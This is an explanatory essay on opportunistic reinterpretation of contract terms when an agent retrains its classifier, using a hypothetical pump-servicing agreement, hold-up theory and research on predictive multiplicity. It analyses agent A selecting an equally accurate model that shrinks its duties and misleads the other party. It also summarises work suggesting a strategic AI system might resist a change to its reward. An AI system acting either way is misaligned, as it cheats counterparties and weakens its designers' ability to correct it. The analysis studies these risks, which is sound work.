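# Opportunistic reinterpretation of agreed terms after an agent retrains its world model

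## What happens to an agreement when one party retrains its model of the world?

Opportunistic reinterpretation means getting more out of an agreement, or giving less under it, without changing its text. It can arise when one party uses a learned model to decide which cases the agreed words cover. If that party later retrains the model, it may exclude some cases that a word used to cover and include others, changing duties and payments in ways the party may have wanted. The subject draws on the economics of contracts, which has long studied how parties exploit gaps in agreements, and on machine learning, where systems routinely classify the same case differently after an update.

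### From a word to a duty

The American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* raised the question of what "landscaping" means. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) based a short test question on the case. A contractor has insurance for claims that arise from his landscaping work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's back yard. A few years later the daughter hurts herself on it, the family sues and wins, and he asks the insurer for the money. The word in the policy hasn't changed since he bought it, but payment depends on whether someone decides that installing the trampoline counts as landscaping.

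Agreements generally create duties by naming a kind of case and attaching a consequence to it. A classifier, which may be a judge, a claims handler or a piece of software, decides whether the case at hand is of that kind. A positive decision triggers the action or payment.

A term has a wording, which is the words on the page, and a coverage, which is the set of actual cases those words apply to, such as a particular trampoline, hedge or pond. Two parties can settle the wording quickly, but they cannot list the coverage because most of the cases have not happened yet. Reinterpretation is a change in a term's coverage while its wording stays the same.

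Purushothama and colleagues put 138 insurance scenarios to 14 open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They asked each question in nine phrasings, some of which only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or made the question negative. The verdicts varied with the model and the phrasing, and matched the judgments of 1,338 American English speakers moderately at best. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party with money at stake could exploit this. Their experiment compared different models, not one model before and after retraining, so it supports only the claim that changing the classifier can change who gets paid even when the text and the facts stay the same.

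In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus asked five frontier systems for advice on breaking a contract when breach would be profitable even after damages. On identical vignettes, the rates at which the systems recommended breach differed by up to 96 percentage points. Advising whether to keep a promise is different from deciding what the promise covers, but here too the outcome depended on the model while the text stayed the same.

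### How retraining moves the line

A world model is the learned model an agent uses to classify situations and predict what will happen. An experienced mechanic, for example, hears a bearing whine, classifies it as "failing" and expects it to seize within the month. Retraining is any later training that changes the world model, whether the agent or its owner chose it. After an email provider updates its spam filter, for instance, a newsletter that used to arrive in the inbox may start going to the junk folder, even though neither the newsletter nor the label "junk" has changed.

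Suppose a maintenance model takes a pump's sensor readings *x* and returns a score *f(x)*, its estimate of the chance that the pump fails within a year. The contract term "at risk" covers the pumps for which *f(x) ≥ c*, where *c* is a fixed cutoff. Retraining replaces *f* with a new function *g*, so the term then covers the pumps for which *g(x) ≥ c*. With a cutoff of 0.20, a pump that scored 0.22 under *f* and scores 0.17 under *g* is no longer covered, although the pump, the cutoff and the contract have not changed.

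The line can also move in less visible ways. "Above normal load" depends on what counts as normal, and if the model learns that from data, new data can lower the baseline so that more pumps sit above it. The new model may also classify failures differently and no longer count a slow leak at a seal as one.

Sometimes the list of at-risk pumps changes because the pumps themselves have worn. Even a model that is never retrained will classify more of them as at risk next year, which is how both sides intended the agreement to work. Reinterpretation means that the model classifies the same pump differently when its condition hasn't changed.

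Whether retraining changes what an agreement covers depends on what the parties meant by its terms. If they meant "at risk" as a matter of fact, retraining changes only what one party believes is covered. When the old and new models disagree about a pump, one of them is wrong, and the other party can try to show which. If they meant "at risk according to your system", the system's output determines the coverage, and there is no further fact to appeal to. The difference may matter less in practice when the same party runs the model, does the work and sends the bill, because its classification stands until somebody challenges it successfully.

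### Who fills the gaps

Practically every contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not settle what each party owes in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This leaves open what each party owes if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they fail to foresee events, find it too expensive to write them all down, or know that no court could verify them. They also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

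The parties may have deliberately left the meaning of "at risk" open. A customer who hires a firm with a learning model presumably wants the benefit of what the model learns, and a definition fixed on the day of signing would lose some of that benefit. A later change in coverage is therefore not necessarily a breach.

According to Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide the cases it leaves open. He calls this the residual control right. In his example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and the parties cannot specify in advance what purity means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights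 to deliver it, because the mine's owner decides what kind of coal to dig. In this example, the definition of "pure" was incomplete from the start. Retraining can also reopen cases that both sides thought they had settled.

Parties accept gaps in a contract partly because they expect someone neutral to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. Law and custom supply the missing term, and both she and her employer could have predicted this when they made the deal.

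That assurance weakens when one of the parties does the classifying. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes a buyer that takes over its supplier and promises that the supplier's division will continue to keep its own net earnings. The buyer now runs the accounting system used to calculate those earnings. Without changing the wording of the promise, it can set depreciation and transfer prices (what one division charges another) in its own favour and misreport which circumstances have arisen.

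### Why the other side cannot simply leave

This matters mainly because the disappointed party often cannot leave without a loss. It may have made a relationship-specific investment, which is spending that loses much of its value outside one relationship. Fitted cupboards, for example, suit one kitchen and are worth little elsewhere. Williamson observes that such spending can turn competition among many bidders into dealings between very few parties. The investment can also continue after the start, as people learn skills on the job that are useful only with one partner.

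A quasi-rent is what a party would lose by leaving once it has invested, so it is the most the other side can take before the party leaves. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day and spends $1,500 a day running it. The remaining $4,000 just covers the daily cost of having bought it. Moved elsewhere, the press would bring in $1,000 a day, so if the site has no other customer, the owner would lose $3,000 a day by leaving. Klein and colleagues call this loss the quasi-rent. If a second publisher on the site would pay $3,500 a day, the owner could switch and clear $2,000 after running costs. The first publisher could then take at most $2,000 a day before the owner switched, and they call this amount the appropriable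 part of the quasi-rent.

Hold-up is the taking of another party's quasi-rent after that party has made a specific investment. A publisher that agreed to pay a press owner $5,500 might plead that the newspaper business is depressed and offer $4,000 instead. The owner has already installed the press and is better off accepting than leaving. The owner can also hold up the publisher by reporting breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs and asking for more money, which a newspaper with no other press available can't easily dispute. Klein and colleagues note that such behaviour is difficult to prove. A report that a machine needs more upkeep than expected is similar to a report that a pump is running above its normal load.

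Opportunism is the pursuit of one's own interest by deceit or by exploiting gaps in an agreement. A builder who quotes for "repairing the roof" and later insists that the roof never included the chimney flashing is being opportunistic if he knew the customer meant to include it. Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, describes opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile" and concedes that the formulation has been controversial. Hold-up does not always need guile, since Hart's mine owner can hold up the power plant openly by demanding a high price for cleaner coal.

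### The pump agreement

In a hypothetical agreement, agent A promises to service any of agent B's 100 pumps that are "at risk". Each service costs A 3 and is worth 10 to B. In return, B pays a fee of 100, plus 2 for each pump it runs "above normal load". B first makes a relationship-specific investment of 40 in sensors that work only with A's system. A's model classifies the pumps under both terms.

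Some time after signing, A retrains its model. The pumps' condition and the way B runs them have not changed.

| Agreed term | Consequence for each pump | Pumps at signing | Pumps after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At risk" | A services it | 20 | 12 |
| "Above normal load" | B pays A 2 | 5 | 10 |

The totals don't show how many individual pumps were reclassified. At least eight pumps no longer count as "at risk", and the number could be as high as 20 if the 12 that now count are all new to the category. At least five pumps now count as above normal load that did not before. B notices fewer service visits and more surcharges. Both changes favour A, and B can't use its sensors with any other contractor.

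### Three explanations for the same numbers

A may have retrained because the new model describes pumps better. Perhaps a year of readings showed that eight of the original 20 had a vibration that looks alarming but is harmless, and that five pumps were under more strain than anyone had realised. This is honest refinement, because A wanted a more accurate model and would have retrained even if the result had been 28 pumps to service.

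The shift may also be accidental drift. Perhaps A retrained its model on another customer's data to handle a new make of pump, and the two boundaries moved as a by-product, without anyone thinking about B's pumps. Williamson's Nobel lecture allows for this under Herbert Simon's phrase "frailty of motive": most people do what they say most of the time without calculating whether it benefits them, and their slips are ordinary friction. The essay *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* goes further, arguing against Williamson that contracts fail for several likely reasons besides opportunism, so an explanation built around opportunism may mislead. B is no better off when the mistake is innocent. If A notices the drift and keeps quiet because it likes the result, its silence is opportunistic even though the drift was accidental.

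A or its owner may instead have chosen or steered the retraining because fewer pumps would then count as at risk and more as heavily loaded. This is a self-serving update, and no one has to falsify a reading to make it. A could train several versions of the model, all about equally accurate over the 100 pumps, and deploy the one that leaves it the least to do. It would have a respectable argument for each classification, even though it didn't choose that version for its accuracy.

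## What would the retraining party gain, and why is this a hold-up?

### What each side ends up with

Suppose all 12 pumps on the new list were also on the old one, and the eight that were removed really did need service. Suppose also that B gains nothing when A services a healthy pump. Before retraining, A services 20 pumps at a cost of 60 and collects the fee of 100 plus 10 in surcharges, so it nets 50. B gets service worth 200, pays 110 and has spent 40 on sensors, so it also nets 50.

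After retraining, A spends 36 to service 12 pumps, collects 120 and nets 84. B pays 120 for service worth 120, so it recovers none of the 40 it spent on sensors.

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of service to B | 200 | 120 | −80 |
| A's cost of servicing | 60 | 36 | −24 |
| B's payment to A | 110 | 120 | +10 |
| B's sensors | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **A nets** | 50 | 84 | +34 |
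| **B nets** | 50 | −40 | −90 |
| **Together** | 100 | 44 | −56 |

B loses 90, but A gains only 34. The extra 10 in surcharges moves from B to A. The missing services were worth 80 to B and would have cost A 24, so skipping them wastes 56.

The 90 is B's whole quasi-rent. Once B had bought the sensors, staying in the agreement was worth 200 − 110 = 90 to it, and leaving was worth nothing. After the retraining, staying is worth nothing too. B gains nothing by leaving, because it can't recover the 40, but it would do better to leave if A dropped one more pump.

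A would rather have taken the 90 through surcharges alone. Counting another 45 pumps as "above normal load" would cost B the same amount, but no services would be lost and A would net 140. However, a model that classifies half the pumps as above normal load would be hard to defend under any reading of "normal". The amount of value the retraining wastes therefore depends on which boundaries A can move without looking absurd.

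If B foresees this, it doesn't sign, and the joint surplus of 100 is lost, including A's 50. If B thinks the retraining has probability *p*, it expects to net 50 − 90*p* and signs only if *p* is below 5/9, or about 56%. A lower fee might not persuade B, because it would leave B with a larger quasi-rent, and if A can move the boundaries as far as it likes, it can take that as well, leaving B at −40 again. So A also has a reason to want a way to promise credibly that it won't do this.

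### How economists explain it

Klein and colleagues asked why a firm sometimes buys its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. They argued that the more specific an investment is to one trading partner, the more that partner can take, and that the cost of guarding against this by contract generally rises faster than the cost of running both businesses together. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses because they need a press at once and can't easily find another. Book publishers can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country, so they generally don't own one.

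Firms also pay for precautions against a hold-up that may never come. Klein and colleagues mention standby equipment, larger stocks, and investments that firms make less specific so that nobody can lock them in. B might buy ordinary sensors that any contractor can read, even if they give poorer warning of a failure.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart shifted the focus from the investment to control of the asset. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights that Hart describes. When one party gains these rights, the other loses them, which inevitably distorts someone's decisions. A owns the model, so in practice it holds the residual right to decide which doubtful pumps are "at risk".

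Giving the model to B would create a smaller temptation in this example. B gains nothing from having healthy pumps serviced, so it has no reason to pad the list, though it could save 10 by finding that no pump is heavily loaded. But B may be worse at building models. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the rule that Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) support, which is that when contracts can't specify every decision, control should go to the party whose unspecifiable decisions matter more to the joint profit. If A's work on the model creates most of the value, the parties may do best to leave it with A and accept some risk of hold-up.

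In their 1988 paper on renegotiation, Hart and Moore assume that a court can tell whether the parties traded but, if they didn't, can't tell which of them refused. A court looking at the pump agreement would have a similar difficulty, because it could easily count A's visits but might not be able to tell how many A owed.

Bolton's *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* (2019) includes excerpts from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) and Klein's *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996). Hart and Moore describe the usual model, in which two parties sign an incomplete contract, learn more about the world, and renegotiate until they reach an efficient outcome. Each party invests too little beforehand because it expects to have to share the benefit with the other.

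In the pump example, B would renegotiate by offering to pay extra for the eight missing services. They cost A 24 and are worth 80 to B, so any price between those figures leaves both better off than no deal. If A and B split the difference, B pays 52, and A then nets 112 and B nets −12. The surplus from the missing services is no longer lost, but A has gained 62 from the retraining instead of 34, and B would still have been better off not signing.

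A customer can be locked in without making a purchase like the sensors. In Hart and Moore's example, a man organising his daughter's wedding can approach many caterers six months ahead, but may not find another a week before. Williamson called this narrowing of choice the "fundamental transformation" in his 1985 book. A customer that has let its own inspectors go because A's system does their job is in much the same position.

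### Written terms as the means of a hold-up

Klein's 1996 article is closer to the pump case because it explains how a party can carry out a hold-up by sticking to the written terms. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. Fisher had to invest in machines and dies useful only for General Motors, and the exclusive deal protected it from the risk that General Motors would threaten to leave. The price was Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%.

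Demand for cars then rose sharply. On Klein's account, Fisher hired workers where it could have bought machines, and put its plants far from the General Motors assembly plant. The formula rewarded this, because every extra $100 that Fisher spent on wages or transport brought it $117.60. General Motors eventually bought the company. Ronald Coase disputed this history in 2000, so it is safer to use the case to illustrate the mechanism than to prove that it happened.

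On this account, a clause that the parties wrote to prevent one hold-up had made another possible. Klein argues that written terms are never perfect, and that a party can insist on a term's literal wording even where it defeats what both sides meant. He concludes that parties sometimes leave things unwritten on purpose, because an informal understanding is easier to abandon when circumstances change.

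He also argues that sophisticated parties can suffer hold-ups. General Motors and Fisher were large, experienced firms that must have seen the flaws in their formula, but they signed because a more complete contract would have cost more to write. B may sign the pump agreement for the same reason, provided it thinks a self-serving update is unlikely enough to make the deal worth the risk.

Klein explains when a hold-up happens using what he calls the self-enforcing range. Each party compares what it could gain from a hold-up with what it would lose afterwards from the end of the relationship and damage to its reputation, and it keeps to the deal while the loss is bigger. If B would have renewed for a second term worth 50 to A, but would refuse after a hold-up, then A has 34 to gain and 50 to lose. The range then protects B, but only if B can tell that A has held it up.

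### What retraining changes

In the usual examples of a hold-up, the party seeking a gain has to ask for it. A publisher says it is short of money and offers less rent, or a mine owner names a price for cleaner coal. Klein notes that people waste real resources during a hold-up convincing each other that the threat exists and how large it is. A makes no threat and doesn't ask to renegotiate. It services the pumps its model classifies as at risk, charges for the ones its model classifies as heavily loaded, and claims to be performing the agreement.

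Fisher Body also claimed to be performing its contract. But to exploit the formula, it had to do something physical, such as hiring more workers or building a plant in the wrong place, and General Motors could apply the 17.6% itself to calculate what this cost. The formula's meaning did not change. In the pump agreement, A changes which physical facts the words refer to, while the facts themselves stay the same.

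This makes it less likely that renegotiation will fix the problem. Before A can sell B the eight missing services, someone has to suggest that those pumps are worth servicing, which contradicts A's classification. A could profitably offer the services as optional extras, but B might wonder why so many of them turn out to be necessary. If A stays quiet to avoid casting doubt on its classification, the waste of 56 continues.

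Hart and Moore distinguish performance within the letter of a contract from performance within its spirit, and assume that courts can enforce only the letter. In their model, a party that feels shortchanged keeps to the letter but withholds some of its goodwill, which they call shading. B might clean the sensors less carefully, or stop mentioning the odd noises that its staff hear. This would add to the loss of 56. Hart and Moore admit that their behavioural assumptions are strong and that no single experiment supports them precisely.

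A's self-serving update is a hold-up if the term means one party taking another's quasi-rent after a specific investment, but not if it requires a threat made in renegotiation. The wider meaning seems more useful here, because B loses the same 90 and has the same reason not to invest whether or not A makes a threat. B would also lose 90 through accidental drift, but A wouldn't have set out to take it.

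### Hold-up when one party is an AI system

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to AI by treating a reward function as a contract. A reward function scores what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. Designers can't score every action in every situation correctly, for much the same reasons that people can't write complete contracts. When the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, the designer and the system have a conflict of interest, even though the designer meant the system to share their goal.

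Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss hold-up in the case of a designer who later finds a better reward function. In an ordinary contract, a party that wants new terms may have to pay the other side to accept them. They suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI system may similarly have to be "bought out". The original reward sets the terms of the bargain, and it could give the system a reason to act early so that it can demand more. They call this part of their paper more speculative because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop.

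In the pump agreement, the change suits A and B wants to keep the old model, whereas their designer wants a change that the system may resist. A and B also start as separate parties with separate interests, so we don't need to assume that a system has turned against its own designer. A could be a perfectly obedient system whose owner picked the cheaper model.

They also borrow a distinction that fits more directly, from Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. An agreement might give B the formal right to dispute any classification, but if only A's system can interpret the sensors, B may have little evidence to dispute it with, and A keeps the real authority.

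### Is this just breach or hidden action?

A lawyer could object that none of this needs a theory of hold-up. If "at risk" is a matter of fact, A breached the contract by delivering only 12 of the 20 services it owed, and B can claim the 80 it lost and the 10 it overpaid.

The lawyer would be right about the breach, but B's quasi-rent would still have been captured by A or lost. Klein and colleagues define opportunistic behaviour as an unanticipated failure to fulfil the contract, so on their definition a hold-up can also be a breach. They add that a party can exploit even a clearly enforceable contract, because delay during litigation hurts the other side. B would have to show that eight pumps needed service when the only system that reads its sensors had scored them as healthy. If B would have to spend more than 90 on evidence and lawyers and couldn't recover it, suing isn't worth it. If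 the agreement defines "at risk" by the output of A's system, there may be no breach.

Hidden action, also called moral hazard, is a closer fit. It means that one party does something the other can't observe, like a contractor who logs visits he never made. A's choice among several candidate models is also hidden from B. But the contractor's customer knows how many visits he is owed and can't observe whether they happened, whereas B can count the visits but doesn't know how many A owed.

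The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay by results. This works here if the two sides can agree on the results without A's model, for instance when a pump seizes and everyone can see it. If the fee depended on how many "failures" A prevented, and what counted as a failure depended on A's model, A could change the meaning of that term by retraining too.

### Does it matter that nobody foresaw the cases?

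Another objection comes from economic theory. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that being unable to describe the future need not leave the parties worse off. Economists who model incomplete contracts usually assume that people can't describe what will happen but can still work out the expected return on their investments. Maskin and Tirole point out that anyone who can work out that return must already have some idea of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The parties can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

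A and B may not know today which vibration signals a failing bearing. But they know that some pumps will cost 3 to service and that the service will be worth 10, and they can agree that A will service those. Later, somebody has to work out which physical pumps they are. Maskin and Tirole compare this link between payoffs and physical actions to a deciphering key.

A court can't verify the key, so the contract sets up a procedure instead. Once the parties know the facts, they propose actions and make claims, and the consequences are designed so that each party does best by telling the truth. The procedure can't refer to physical features that nobody could describe at signing. For example, it can include a rule to carry out whatever the first party proposes, but not a rule to produce the higher-quality good.

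The vagueness of "at risk" does not alone explain why B lost its 90. Under a well-designed procedure, that vagueness might have done no harm. But the pump agreement relies on A's model to interpret the term, and no procedure stops A from changing the model.

The result also depends on conditions that retraining may upset:

- Both parties learn the true state of affairs afterwards. B may not, since a neglected pump can run for months before it fails. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the result survives when one party knows more, but they don't prove it.
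- The parties start with the same beliefs about what might happen. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that this too could be relaxed. B's beliefs would still have to include the chance that A retrains and what that would cost. A customer who has never thought about retraining can't put a probability on it.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they are at least slightly averse to risk. Hart and Moore replied in 1999 that the solution fails when renegotiation can't be ruled out.
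- The contract has to treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's payoff. In the pump agreement that would mean ignoring a new label for a vibration if the value and cost of servicing the pump hadn't changed.

Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* accepts that indescribable events can matter when such conditions fail. For the pump agreement, the doubtful condition is that B learns the truth in time to use the procedure. If B does, Maskin and Tirole's argument suggests the parties could have protected themselves at signing. Otherwise, A's private control of the classifier remains a problem even if the parties foresaw every possible payoff.

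### When the parties draw different distinctions

Maskin and Tirole assume that people eventually agree about what has happened. Simon Grant, Jeff Kline and John Quiggin have studied contracts between people who may not. Their 2006 paper *Lost in Translation* is about clauses that the two sides interpret differently in good faith. They give one reason for this in *Differential awareness, ambiguity, and incomplete contracts* (2012). Each party distinguishes fewer situations than there really are, so the two may disagree about which situation they are in, and therefore about what the contract requires.

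Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2012), in *A matter of interpretation*, formalise the problem using contracts built from instructions of the form "if test *t* is satisfied, do *a*; otherwise do *b*". The parties use the same words for the tests but may reach different verdicts. A test is conclusive for one party if, whenever she finds it satisfied, she can be sure the other party will too. A test that is conclusive for both parties is unambiguous.

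Suppose A applies a stricter standard than B. Whenever A finds a pump at risk, B agrees, so the test is conclusive for A but not for B, because A may disagree when B finds a pump at risk. The two agreed about 20 pumps at signing. If B still judges the pumps as it did then, A's retraining has brought eight of them into dispute, and A wins each dispute by default because it decides where to send the mechanic.

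The published version of the paper, *A matter of interpretation* (2014), concludes that parties who are sufficiently averse to this kind of ambiguity will choose liquidated damages, a fixed sum payable on default, and give up some opportunities to share risk. The fixed sum appeals to them because it leaves less to argue about.

A simpler contract could destroy most of what the parties to the pump agreement hoped to gain. If A serviced 20 pumps picked at random, about four would need it, so the work would cost 60 and give B 40 of value. Servicing all 100 would cost 300 and produce 200 of value. The agreement is worthwhile only because somebody can tell which pumps are at risk, so B can't easily protect itself by removing the term.

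Grant and colleagues study honest disagreement. In their models, the parties bring different interpretations to the contract, and neither picks a new one after the other has invested. A self-serving update lets A pick a new interpretation after B has invested, so B's expected cost of a dispute depends on A's incentives as well as on the ambiguity of the words.

### Why retrain when lying is cheaper?

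A could leave its model alone, privately identify 20 pumps as at risk, and tell B that there are 12. This would save the cost of retraining, but it would leave a record showing that A's invoices contradict its own model. After a self-serving update, the model's output matches the invoices, and the staff who send them can believe they are correct. A no longer has to lie about each pump, though if it hides why it chose the new model, it may still be guilty of the "incomplete or distorted disclosure of information" that Williamson included in his 1985 definition of opportunism.

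The retraining party may also gain a strategic advantage. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who let learning software act for them in a repeated game. Each user tells the software something about their situation, such as a production cost, and the software learns to do as well as it can on that basis. Kolumbus and Nisan show that users sometimes profit by misleading their own software, even though telling it the truth would seem the obvious choice.

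One of their examples is a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The price is 1 − *q₁* − *q₂*, where *q₁* and *q₂* are the firms' outputs, and each unit really costs either firm 1/2. If firm 1 reports a cost of *x₁* to its software and firm 2 reports *x₂*, firm 1's output settles at (1 + *x₂* − 2*x₁*)/3, and firm 2's follows the same formula with the costs swapped. Each firm's profit is still calculated using the true cost of 1/2 per unit.

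| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both truthful) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1 gives its own software a falsely low production cost, so the software produces more. The extra output lowers the price, which on its own would reduce firm 1's profit. But the other firm's software learns to produce less in response, and firm 1's profit rises by an eighth, from 1/36 to 1/32.

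Firm 1 couldn't get this result just by announcing that it would produce 1/4. Once its rival had cut back to 1/8, firm 1's most profitable output at its true cost would be 3/16, and software using the true cost would move towards that output. The rival's software would then expand again, until both were back at 1/6. Software with the wrong cost keeps producing 1/4 because that is the most profitable output at the cost it uses.

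The other firm can do the same. When both choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 and earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had told the truth. But in another game that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, both users mislead their software and end up better off than if they had reported truthfully.

The corresponding advantage for A would be that B can't easily persuade it to back down. If A still privately classified the eight pumps as at risk, it might give way when B argued hard enough. An agent that relies on the retrained model has no such private view. B may then decide that arguing is pointless, and either pay for the extra services or go without them.

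*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) has a related result about models of the world. In its theory, each player's model is a set of beliefs the player considers possible, and the player acts on the belief that best fits its data. A model is misspecified if the set doesn't contain the truth. Models whose users actually earn more spread through the population, whether or not the models are correct.

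An agent can do better with a wrong model than with a correct one. He and Libgober construct a wrong model that resembles an illusion of control, in which users think the outcome depends only on their own strategy and ignore the opponent's. They therefore act as if they had committed to the best possible strategy against a well-informed opponent, who then has to adapt. He and Libgober also identify conditions under which a wrong model can beat the correct one only if its users keep learning, because a fixed false belief can't adjust from one game to the next. So a model whose errors benefit its user may still respond to new data, and continued learning by A would not show that A had adopted its model in good faith.

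Neither paper studies contracts. The firms in the Cournot market have no obligations to each other. A's gain of 34 comes from doing less work and charging more, whether or not B reacts. The papers support the narrower point that an agent can profit from acting on a false model even when it could have had a true one.

Retraining might also cost A money. Firm 1 would lose money by overproducing if its rival didn't respond. Similarly, A's retrained model would be wrong about eight pumps, so A might order too few spare parts or give bad advice to other customers with similar equipment. The update is profitable only if these losses and the cost of training total less than 34. A could keep an accurate model for its own planning and use the retrained one for B, but then it would again have a record that contradicts its invoices.

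In He and Libgober's theory, players can see which group their opponent belongs to, and therefore which model that opponent uses. B can see only 12 visits and 10 surcharges. If A retrains in secret, B may keep arguing because it doesn't know that A now relies on a model that leads it to refuse to concede. If A announces the new model to discourage B from arguing, B also learns when the boundaries moved and can ask why.

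## Could an agent retrain so that its duties shrink and the other side's grow?

### The choice A would face

A can't simply deploy the model that leaves it the least to do. A model that put no pumps on the at-risk list would be useless to A's other customers, and B would object at once if the model classified a pump with a cracked housing as healthy. A self-serving model therefore has to be nearly as accurate as the best one available. It must also give the reference cases, a set of examples, the same classifications that both parties accepted when they made the agreement.

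Let *r(h)* be the error rate of a candidate model *h*, meaning the share of test cases it classifies wrongly, and let *r₀* be the lowest error rate A can achieve. Let *a(h)* be the cost of everything A owes when *h* classifies the pumps, and *b(h)* the cost of everything B owes. A's problem is then to

choose *h* to minimise *a(h) − b(h)*,

subject to *r(h) ≤ r₀ + ε*, and to *h(c)* being the agreed answer for every reference case *c*.

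The margin *ε* is the loss of accuracy that A can get away with. In the pump agreement, *a(h)* is 3 for each pump at risk and *b(h)* is 2 for each pump above normal load. The flat fee of 100 drops out because no model changes it. The retraining lowered *a(h)* − *b(h)* from 50 to 16, so A gained 34. An honest A would minimise *r(h)* alone and accept whatever lists resulted.

If only one model satisfies both constraints, A has no choice of model. A's possible gain depends on how many models satisfy them and how differently those models classify B's pumps.

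### Why there are many good models

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call it "predictive multiplicity" when about equally accurate models classify individual cases differently. They illustrate it with 100 cases that each have two yes-or-no features. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, can get any three combinations right but not all four. That gives four classifiers with the same error rate of 25%. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same answer from all four.

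In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate *β* and an average infectious period *D*. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate *β − 1/D*, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with an infectious period of 5 days fits as well as a rate of 0.4 with a period of 10 days, because both give 0.3. Two models that D'Amour's team fitted to the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. If a contract released money according to the expected peak, the payment would depend on which pair of values the training happened to find.

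### The most that two models can disagree

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the models' total errors. If the models make *e₁* and *e₂* errors, and both are wrong on *s* cases, they disagree on *e₁ + e₂ − 2s* cases.

Marx and colleagues prove the same bound geometrically. A model within the margin has an error rate of at most *r₀ + ε*, so it can disagree with the best model on at most *2r₀ + ε* of the cases. Their example with 100 cases reaches this limit, because its two models are each wrong on 25% of the cases and disagree on 50%.

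A can reclassify fewer cases when accurate models are available. If the best model is right 95% of the time and A can lose one percentage point of accuracy, the new model can reclassify at most 11% of cases. If the best model is right only 70% of the time, the limit is 61%.

A also cares which kind of error a model makes. Suppose 20 of 100 pumps are at risk and a model makes four mistakes, so it is 96% accurate. If it misses four pumps that need service, it lists 16 and A's servicing costs are 48. If it includes four healthy pumps instead, it lists 24 and the costs are 72.

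Language models that grade answers show this pattern. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with the correct answer and a proposed one, and asked whether the proposed answer was right. They varied the model, the prompt and the amount of reasoning to produce 60 graders, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On the 124 questions where nearly all the graders agreed, three models erred only by rejecting correct answers, and another erred only by accepting wrong ones. The accuracy figures are slightly uncertain because the right verdicts came partly from a majority vote of the graders.

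The bound assumes that the right answers stay the same. If A can relabel the test cases, or if the agreement defines "at risk" as whatever A's system outputs, A can reclassify as many pumps as it likes without adding to its errors.

### Why overall accuracy hides the change

A's update would look bad if it were tested only on B's 100 pumps. If the original list was right, dropping eight pumps raises the error rate for "at risk" from zero to 8%. But A would normally evaluate a model on cases from all its customers. If the old model got 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, the new one gets 508 wrong, and accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, from 95.00% to 94.92%. Drawing a different 10,000 cases would typically change the accuracy by about 0.2 points through chance alone.

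The loss may also not show up in overall accuracy. If the new model corrects eight mistakes about other customers' pumps, accuracy stays at 95%, and A can truthfully report that the update did no harm overall. A big customer is better protected, because if B owned 5,000 of the 10,000 pumps and the new model made new mistakes on 8% of them, overall accuracy would drop to 91% unless A offset the loss with improvements elsewhere.

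An accuracy test may also use a different cutoff from the contract. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that return the same yes-or-no answer for every case, even though one scores a case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A test that counts right and wrong answers gives both models the same result, but under a contract with a cutoff of 20%, only the second model puts that case on the list.

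### How much good models disagree in practice

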